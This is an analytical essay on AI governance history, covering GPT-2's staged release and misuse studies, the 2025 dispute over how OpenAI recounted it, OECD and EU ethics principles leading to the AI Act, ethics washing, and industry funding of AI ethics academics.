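OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full model, but it had released the smaller of the two only three months before. In a staged release, each published model becomes the baseline for the next, so every step can look small even if the total change is large. The experiment also used a single news story, so it is weak evidence about spam or online abuse.

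The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on the writings and speeches of white supremacists, Marxist-Leninists, jihadists and anarchists. Each copy soon picked up the vocabulary and arguments of its sources, with some lapses. The copy trained on white supremacist texts wrote a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the killers' manifestos in its training data set out such arguments in order to refute them. The experiment showed that extremists could use the model this way, but not that any had.

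OpenAI also monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but few explicit plans and no progress towards carrying them out. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues admit that they could not see what states and skilled criminals were doing, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Their finding of minimal misuse is therefore good evidence about amateurs but not about the people with the most money and skill.

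In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in The Gradient, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that OpenAI had overstated the danger of GPT-2. He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments have to keep from people, from deceptive ones such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them. He also found contradictions in the sample story OpenAI had showcased, in which unicorns seem to have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

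Zhang was right about the model's limits. Solaiman and colleagues found it hard to get consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 without much human supervision. His Photoshop argument supports publicity more than it supports publishing the model, because people can learn what a program does from a demonstration. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive technologies and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, but it never did.

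### Time for defenders

OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum* he conceded that his version performed significantly worse than the original.

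Two master's students at Brown University published their replication of GPT-2 in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and said that the students had no previous experience with language models. It argued that many people could do the same. It also argued that withholding large language models held back defenders, because the models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

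The delay therefore lasted about six months for anyone with $50,000 and some skill, and nine months for everyone else. OpenAI spent much of that time on detection. It tested a simple detector on an equal mix of web pages and GPT-2 texts, where guessing would have been right half the time. On unrestricted output, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. A better detector, which OpenAI built on another language model, RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time for the largest version.

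OpenAI thought a detector in real use would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. A detector with 95% accuracy would fall well short of that. If it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts, a platform with a million genuine posts a day would mislabel 50,000 of them daily. Further training of the model also reduced detection accuracy. One method, which used GPT-2 itself as the detector, dropped from between 83% and 85% to 76% after further training on Amazon reviews.

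The Middlebury researchers found a partial way round this. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of the text from their extremist models, but it almost never flagged human writing. So if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from one account or network, an investigator would have reason to be suspicious. Solaiman and colleagues also expected platforms to use other signs, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. By November, defenders knew they could not rely on the text alone, but they did not yet have a reliable defence.

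By then other developers had released larger models, so the last few months of delay could have done little to protect the public. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway, to give other researchers a complete example of a staged release.

### An example for other laboratories

Brundage acknowledged that laboratories had held back results before. He thought OpenAI's decision was new in giving possible misuse as the reason and in doing so publicly, to establish "an explicit norm at AI Labs". Clark compared the announcement to a lawnmower company opening its press campaign by saying that its mowers leak a little oil. He expected a better public discussion if a laboratory raised the faults itself.

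Many researchers saw the decision as a publicity stunt. Howard reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration of the model. Clark's comparison confirms that press coverage was part of the plan, but it does not settle the motive, since a laboratory that wanted a public debate would also have called reporters. Solaiman and colleagues believed that the coverage had led people on the forums to begin discussing misuse of GPT-2.

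Zhang was more worried about research. He argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could download one another's work, check it and build on it, and he feared that other laboratories would follow OpenAI in closing theirs. OpenAI offered the partnerships and a large collection of sample texts, but the partnerships covered only four institutions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that each agreement took long negotiation, that every extra partner made a leak more likely, and that researchers with little computing power could fall further behind. Communication was also poor. The Brown team tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about technical details and failed, while OpenAI complained that it could seldom find out how far other groups had got in copying the model.

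Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built GROVER to both write and detect fake news, at first held back its larger versions. Hugging Face kept some of its language models private, and AI21 Labs published a model no larger than those already available. In June 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI began a joint project on publication norms. Shevlane, who followed the subject until 2021, found minor successes but slow progress and resistance from researchers. Solaiman and colleagues recognised that one laboratory's restraint achieves little if another publishes the same thing, and they asked laboratories to talk to one another before publishing.

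### The dispute of March 2025

Six years later, OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a laboratory could only prepare by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as the example. It now believed that AI improves gradually and that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI did not use the word "mistake", but Nolan read the passage as a concession to the critics of 2019.

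Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous October, accused it of rewriting history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each. He said no part of the decision depended on thinking that AGI would come suddenly. His main concern was the burden of proof, because he thought the passage implied that a company should keep releasing models unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

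The records from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. In February OpenAI justified its decision by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, without mentioning AGI, and in an interview that day Brundage said the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change. OpenAI's version also has some support, because the company had called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right "today", and looked ahead to a time when the field would need rules for publication. The decision was a rehearsal in that sense, but a laboratory can prepare for stronger models without expecting a sudden leap.

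Brundage's "100%" is too strong, though. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI mostly keeps its models on its own computers and can withdraw them, but it could not recall the GPT-2 files after publishing them.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in February 2019 what the model would make possible. He warned that a company that waits for visible harm while AI improves exponentially will always respond too late. The lack of known harm does not show that the caution was excessive. The delay was a small burden on OpenAI and its users, and publishing a dangerous model could not have been undone.

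### Later releases

The closest successor was GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own computers and opened to outside developers in June 2020, starting with a private trial. OpenAI gradually increased the number of users, whereas with GPT-2 it had released progressively larger versions of the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as its first author, cites the GPT-2 research as background to the company's approach, and Shevlane treats the two releases as successive attempts to control who gets access to AI research.

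Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that someone would eventually build a public service for producing text at scale, and called such easy-to-use tools "a substantial threat". OpenAI opened such a service seven months later, though the company could refuse customers.

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, often in ways that it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of generated texts because it feared long pieces of propaganda, but the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. This experience is the best evidence for the view that OpenAI took in 2025. OpenAI had listed spam among its fears in 2019 and had seen people discuss it on the forums, but it learned which kinds of misuse were common only once people were using a model.

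On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but refused to release it to the public, instead giving a small group of organisations access for cybersecurity testing. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous to release since GPT-2, and that some security experts doubted the most alarming claims. The Decoder thought the evidence was much stronger than in 2019, because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The delay also had a clearer use than in 2019, since software makers can repair vulnerabilities if they learn of them before attackers do. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, later in the year.

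The evidence that Anthropic drew on the GPT-2 case is circumstantial. Gizmodo pointed out that three of its founders, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, worked at OpenAI in 2019, and Amodei and Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* called the launch a return to "OpenAI’s early playbook", but this only describes a resemblance. A company that found a dangerous capability in its model might have restricted access without the GPT-2 precedent.

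## Ethical principles as a first step towards law

OpenAI hoped that other laboratories would copy its handling of GPT-2, although no law required them to. Between 2016 and 2019, many other organisations also tried to influence AI without legislation by publishing lists of ethical principles. There were dozens of these lists, including the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 and Google's principles of 2018, and very few were binding. When critics objected to this, supporters often described the principles as a first step that governments could later turn into law.

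### "Templates for law"

Jack Clark of OpenAI made this argument to Congress in April 2018. He wanted researchers, companies and policymakers to work out ethical norms together. If they did, Clark wrote, it would be much easier to regulate the effects of AI later, because the community would already have settled on conventions that "can become templates for law". The argument has three premises:

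1. The people who build, sell and regulate AI will agree on norms.
2. Agreement will change how they behave.
3. Legislators will then write the agreed norms into law.

The OECD had set a precedent in 1980 with non-binding privacy guidelines, which legislators in several countries later drew on for data protection laws.

As evidence, Clark wrote that operators usually made substantive changes when researchers showed that their AI systems were biased. But those operators were responding to published findings about their own products, and a company that has merely agreed that AI should be fair is under no such pressure. Clark also counted it as an advantage that the changes happened "without the need for hard laws", which weakens the rest of his argument, because legislators have less reason to codify norms that work well without law.

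Many officials and experts shared his preference for norms. *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, a comparison of 49 AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2018, describes great enthusiasm for codes of ethics and much more caution about regulation. Some of the documents include the objection that nobody could define AI clearly enough to regulate it. Hardly anyone raised this objection to codes of ethics, though they also need a definition of AI.

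### What 84 documents agreed on

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of the Swiss university ETH Zurich examined how far the lists agreed. No library catalogues such documents, so they had to search for them. They found 27 through four web pages that collected links, and another 28 through six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles", checking up to 200 results for each. They found 17 more by following references, and added 12 that they came across before they stopped on 23 April 2019. They included documents that came from an institution, dealt with AI and took a moral position on what people should do. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles.

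Of the 84 documents, 88% appeared after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States, 14 from Britain, and 19 from the other EU countries and EU institutions. No African or South American country had issued one, and Jobin told Science Business (2019) that "the global south is missing". China is missing too, but this is weak evidence that it had no such documents, because the researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and a Chinese coalition published the Beijing AI Principles the month after the search ended.

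No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Where the documents differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: that AI is in use, its source code, its data, its limits or the money invested in it |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to correct bias by technical means or to give people a right of appeal |
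| Avoiding harm | 60 | Whether to avoid harm at all costs or weigh it against benefits |
| Responsibility | 60 | Who should answer for harm: developers, designers, institutions, the industry or even the AI itself |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical measures, more research or new law |

Sustainability appeared in only 14 documents, human dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

Some of the remedies conflict. Reducing bias may require more data about minorities, while respecting privacy means letting people keep their data to themselves. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits as a route to transparency, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Legislators would have to decide whether outsiders should be able to inspect companies, which audits allow and technical solutions may not.

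The counts make the agreement look broader than it was. They record whether a document mentions a principle, not how much weight the principle has. The 84 documents include two editions of the same engineering guidelines and three annual reports by the AI Now Institute, so some organisations count more than once. They also include OpenAI's Charter and the White House report of 2016, which are not lists of principles in the ordinary sense. The finding that the documents diverge is more reliable, since it comes from close reading.

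*From What to How* (2019) compared the EU, OECD and Beijing principles and called the consensus "fragile" for a similar reason. The lists had gaps and used different words, so nobody could be sure they meant the same things.

### Why medicine is a poor model

The shared principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, which doctors do use. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that this resemblance is misleading, because principles work in medicine with the help of four things that AI development lacks.

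- **A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers in companies answer to managers and shareholders, and the people whom their systems judge are often not even the customers.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have learned from scandals what a good doctor must not do. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable record.
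- **Ways of applying principles.** Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of earlier cases that help people decide what a principle requires in a particular case.
- **Accountability.** Patients can sue a negligent doctor, who may also lose the right to practise. The main professional societies in computing can only expel a member, who can carry on working.

Without these, Mittelstadt argued, words such as "fairness" hide disagreement. For example, when ProPublica investigated a scoring tool for criminal defendants in 2016, it objected that the tool's errors fell unequally on black and white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Each side was using a reasonable meaning of "fair", and both could have signed any of the 68 documents that mention justice or fairness.

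Mittelstadt also cites evidence on whether codes of ethics change behaviour. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of many studies found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. None of this research was about AI principles, but it gives little reason to expect that publishing a list of them is enough to change behaviour.

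*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed a way to enforce companies' ethical principles. Internal auditors would check each system against the company's own principles before release. They would have to decide whether the system met even a vaguely worded principle, though the company would still write the principles and employ the auditors.

Mittelstadt wrote that the approach based on principles would deserve to be called a success if it produced a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. He feared that company declarations would instead give policymakers "a reason not to pursue new regulation". His comparison with medicine includes a case in which the law came before the principles, the reverse of Clark's order. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials had left black men with syphilis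 untreated. A commission created by that law then set out ethical principles in the Belmont Report in 1978.

### The OECD principles of May 2019

The OECD produced the first set of AI principles that governments adopted together. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to form an expert group to propose principles that would foster trust in AI and its adoption. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May.

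The OECD's list of members has 55 names, 33 of them from national delegations or the European Commission. Organised business had four seats, and trade unions and civil society had two each. The 13 invited experts included Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, and Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics unit. In all, nine members worked for companies or AI laboratories, and the four who represented organised business all had jobs in public policy or government affairs.

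USCIB, an association that represents American business abroad, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation. USCIB had a reason to emphasize its members' influence, but the companies did take part in the drafting from the start, while only a handful of campaigners and trade unionists represented most people affected by AI. Governments had a majority in the group and the final say in the committee, so the companies could not have imposed a text that officials disliked.

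AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that all 36 OECD member countries signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the same text.

The agreement was so wide partly because it required little. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone involved in AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Many of the duties are qualified by phrases such as "appropriate to the context". The five recommendations to governments cover research, data and infrastructure, the policy environment, skills, and international cooperation. Governments agreed to review their regulations to encourage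 innovation but did not promise to pass any law on AI. The Trump administration could therefore sign in May 2019 and warn its agencies against needless regulation the following January without contradicting itself.

In its review five years later, the OECD (2024) concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation. It counted 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 countries that had signed up by then had a national AI strategy. But governments had reported these initiatives themselves, and some, such as Canada's strategy, were older than the principles. The figures also cover only what governments announced and do not measure how companies behaved.

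### A definition that became law

The OECD had more influence on law through its definition of AI. A subgroup of the experts, led by a Mexican telecommunications regulator and a Slovenian AI researcher, worked on the question "What is AI?" The 2019 Recommendation described an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The European Commission borrowed heavily from the definition in its draft law that April.

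In November 2023, as EU legislators were finishing the AI Act, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The new version covers systems whose objectives nobody has stated explicitly and allows for systems that change after release. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, to clearly include programs that generate text and images. The EU adopted the updated definition in the Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted it in its AI convention.

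The definition spread more easily than the principles because legislators needed a definition, found one hard to write, and could borrow this one without taking a position on what companies should do. It also answered one pre-2019 objection to regulation, that nobody could say what AI was. But a definition only settles which systems a law covers, without imposing a duty on anyone.

Governments mostly incorporated the principles themselves into more soft law. Britain and Israel reflected them in their own non-binding principles, and Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them in national strategies or governance frameworks.

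### The EU's expert group and its red lines

The European Commission appointed its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member. He and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI systems that people can no longer understand and control. Metzinger recalled in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives, and others who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether.

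In March 2019, before publication, Metzinger complained in his slides *AI at the service of society* that industry dominated the guidelines and that no non-negotiable red lines remained. *No red lines*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, drew on interviews with him and other members. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with Metzinger's criticism and wrote that he had helped him with text that was left out of the final version. Most of this account comes from people who lost the argument, and the industry members may remember it differently, but anyone can confirm the outcome by comparing the proposed prohibitions with the published text.

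The group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019. They rest on four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), from which the experts derived seven practical requirements and a list of questions for developers. The guidelines list autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens as "critical concerns" but do not prohibit them. Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject.

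The red lines returned in June 2019, when the group's second report recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and regulation whose strictness matched the level of risk. The same 52 people were involved in both reports, which makes it harder to explain the April text as a simple industry veto. Members may have found a ban easier to accept as advice to legislators than in a document about good practice.

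### The law proposed in 2021

The Commission's white paper of February 2020, which outlined rules for high-risk AI, disappointed two members of the group, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few uses and impose detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to carry a notice, and most other systems would face no new duties. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

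The Commission explained that the duties for high-risk systems derived from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Counterpart in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, overrule and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
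| Privacy and data governance | Quality standards for training data, with privacy left mainly to existing law |
| Transparency | Technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of training data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards, but no right for affected people to complain |

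The Commission kept the requirements that engineers can document and test. It made those that depended on a judgement about society voluntary or reduced them to a technical check. For most high-risk systems, companies would assess their own compliance.

The Commission turned one of the three red lines into a proposed ban, on social scoring by public authorities. Its proposal excluded military systems and did not prohibit systems beyond human understanding or control, although the oversight duty for high-risk systems partly addressed these. The Commission also proposed to restrict live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children.

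### Ethics washing

The opposite view to Clark's was that principles would keep law away. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments often saw ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. In an example quoted in DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, he described a member of DeepMind's ethics team who, at a conference in 2018, stressed how ethically the company behaved but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner also coined "ethics shopping" for choosing whichever ethical framework is convenient. He proposed tests for a serious commitment, including independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law.

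Metzinger told Times Higher Education that companies were cultivating ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. He also thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy.

This charge concerns the companies' motives, the content of the principles and their effects, and the evidence differs for each. Nobody has shown from the companies' own records that they adopted principles in order to avoid law, though some companies were certainly arguing against regulation at the same time. The loss of the red lines supports Metzinger on content. He was too pessimistic about the effects in Europe, where the Commission proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines. The guidelines may have delayed that law, but the experts' work also gave officials much of its text. No general AI law followed in the United States, which fits the charge, but Congress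 had passed none before the principles either.

People who had helped write principles offered several replies. *From What to How*, whose authors include Luciano Floridi, a member of the EU's expert group, accepts that the gap between principles and practice is large but argues that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework. This is a fair defence of principles as a shared vocabulary, and the later use of the OECD definition supports it.

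Metzinger himself defended the European project. When Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine about universities, asked whether insisting on ethical standards had been a mistake, he called the basic idea exactly right. He argued that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, and that ethically trustworthy AI could be its selling point. The OECD governments had made a similar case in 2019, describing trustworthiness as something companies could compete on. But customers can reward trustworthy products only if they can tell which ones are trustworthy, and that requires tests and penalties for false claims, so Metzinger's economic defence of ethics also supports the case for law.

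In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepted that companies were using the language of ethics to support self-regulation, but objected to critics who reduced ethics to company boards and codes. Legislators still need moral reasoning to decide what to prohibit, as the expert group's dispute over red lines showed.

### Which premises held

Actors agreed on the OECD principles, as had been assumed, but agreement required very general wording. It is unknown whether the agreement changed anyone's conduct. Legislators codified the OECD's definition of an AI system but left the principles as soft law.

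The EU's experts agreed on good practice for the guidelines but not, at first, on what to forbid. There is again no good evidence that the guidelines changed how companies behaved, since the organisations that tried them out were volunteers and probably among the more careful. The premise that legislators would turn the norms into law held best in this case, and the guidelines come closest to the template that Clark described.

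The guidelines supplied much of the content of the law, but they were not the reason for it. The Commission had planned a legal framework alongside the ethical one in its April 2018 strategy, before it appointed the experts. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, about to become its president, promised AI legislation within her first hundred days. The Commission also did not wait for companies to adopt the norms voluntarily. Widespread voluntary adoption would have weakened the case for a binding law.

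Something similar happened at the Council of Europe, whose committee on AI was studying whether a treaty was needed. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report to the committee, built on their survey. In both places officials were already considering binding rules and could use existing ethical principles. Congress, to which Clark had made his argument, had no such plan, and when it adopted the OECD's definition of AI in 2021, it attached no duties for companies.

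## How far companies and funders steered the debate

Unenforceable principles suited companies that wanted no binding rules on AI, but this does not prove that those companies caused their adoption. Officials had their own reasons to prefer guidance to law, and US officials had preferred it for the internet since 1997.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In the 2010s the United States had no AI regulator to capture and almost no AI rules, so critics made the broader charge that companies had captured the discussion from which the rules would later come.

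### Four kinds of influence

A company or a donor can influence policy in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Kind of influence | What the company or donor does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Gets officials to take up a question or leave it alone | Dated records in which the company raises the question first and officials respond |
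| Supplying vocabulary and experts | Provides the terms of the discussion and the people whom officials consult | Official texts with a company's wording, where other wording would have led to a different result |
| Paying for research | Funds academics, institutes and conferences | Funded researchers who choose different questions, or reach different conclusions, from similar researchers without the money |
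| Lobbying on particular rules | Asks for a change to a bill or regulation | Drafts from before and after, along with the company's requests |

A list of company grants to professors shows which professors received money, but not whether the money changed their conclusions, let alone a law.

Shared vocabulary is hard to interpret because officials and outside groups borrow phrases from each other. In July 2016 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with offices in Washington and Brussels, told the White House that forcing companies to open their AI software to the public would slow investment. It recommended "responsibility by design" instead, so that companies could police themselves and regulators could audit a system if evidence of harm appeared. The think tank took the phrase from a member of the Federal Trade Commission and compared it to a similar White House slogan.

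The center's letter appears in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Anyone could reply, and one person who signed as a concerned truck driver warned that AI research would automate one of the most common jobs in the country. Unlike the think tanks, the driver had no staff to press the point afterwards.

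### The charge against "ethical AI"

The best-known case that industry had skewed the field of AI ethics is Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in 2019. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, under its director, Joichi Ito, and stopped in August 2019 after Ito apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

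Ochigame distinguished three possible outcomes for a controversial technology: no law, a mild law that requires technical adjustments, or a strict law that limits or bans its use. Companies could accept either of the first two, and he argued that talk of "ethical AI" gave them a respectable way to oppose the third. His example was facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, all banned it in some form, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a less restrictive law that would require tests for bias. He added that large firms may even prefer mild regulation to none, because they can afford specialists to comply with it, an argument similar to George Stigler's theory that industries shape regulation for their own benefit.

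Much of Ochigame's evidence concerns money and careers. From 2017 Ito helped direct a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance, shared between MIT and Harvard. The fund's first director had been Google's global public policy lead for AI. The fund helped create an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored. A Microsoft researcher ran the Data & Society institute, which began with a Microsoft grant. A former Google vice-president co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

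Ochigame's most detailed example is a dispute inside the Partnership on AI. California was replacing cash bail under S.B. 10, which relied more heavily on software that scores defendants' risk. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement for the state's Judicial Council. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether, because it learns from records of arrests and convictions, which are a poor guide to who commits crimes. They objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. The staff then added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession and urged Ito to take the Media Lab out of the Partnership. Ito complained privately that its members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed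 in.

The dispute is good evidence that a body founded by companies could attach the names of universities and campaign groups to a position that some of their own people rejected. It is weaker evidence that companies were protecting their business because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the large companies in the Partnership sold software for bail decisions. The statement did not decide the matter, since Californian voters rejected S.B. 10 in a 2020 referendum.

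Ochigame's larger claim is that most of the well-funded work on AI ethics matched the industry's agenda. He offers no count, and some of his own examples fit the claim poorly. The AI Now Institute took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, yet it was one of the companies' most persistent critics and called for strict regulation of facial recognition in 2018. He also describes how Cynthia Dwork, a Microsoft computer scientist, came to co-write an influential 2012 paper on fair algorithms. She had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and her managers encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame presents this as corporate capture of her ideas, though he thinks her intentions were honest. But a company that funds research to avoid trouble with regulators is responding to the law rather than escaping it. The danger is that the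 company also gets to influence what counts as compliance.

Ochigame's three outcomes show a further problem with the charge that ethics replaced law. A legal duty to test for bias is still a law, so a company that supports one is steering legislators towards a weaker rule. There is direct evidence for that narrower charge in Washington state, where Microsoft lobbied for a particular kind of bill. AI Myths, a website about misconceptions in the field, calls Ochigame's article "inflammatory" and treats fear of regulation as only one possible reason for the sudden enthusiasm for principles. Another possible reason was a series of scandals. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled a picture of a black couple as gorillas, and public criticism of algorithms grew the next year.

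The four city bans also show that talk of ethics did not always prevent strict laws, even in the companies' home region. In Europe, the same companies faced a proposal for binding rules two years after the EU issued its guidelines. If the companies had similar influence in Europe and the United States, something else must explain why Congress did not act.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) tried to quantify the funding. It compared large technology companies with cigarette makers, which responded to early evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by paying for science. In 1954 the cigarette makers promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with public health experts. Their research council later boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers often chose the projects, rejecting proposals that acknowledged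 smoking was dangerous and funding work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The paper's title alludes to the industry's "Whitecoat" project, which recruited sympathetic scientists.

For the main study, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants and awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the count to include ties such as a doctoral fellowship, an internship or a consulting job at any point in a career. They classed professors as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

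| Group | Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Works on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Has published on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out the many professors whose funding was unclear, including 16 of the 49 who had written on ethics. Among those 49, the share with direct funding would be 39% if none of the 16 had it and 71% if all of them did, so company money was common in either case.

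The middle row of the table weakens the claim that companies were buying influence over ethics in particular. Professors who worked on AI received direct funding at the same rate as those who wrote about its ethics, as one would expect if companies simply funded AI research and some recipients also wrote about ethics. The gap in wider ties, 97% against 88%, amounts to about three people.

More seriously, Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the work of funded and unfunded professors. Tobacco researchers had made a comparison of this kind for symposia on second-hand smoke, and found that industry-sponsored ones were more skewed and of poorer quality than others. A similar study of AI ethics could have compared funded professors with the 14 known to have had no direct funding. A comparison based on wider ties would have been almost impossible, because only one professor was known to have none.

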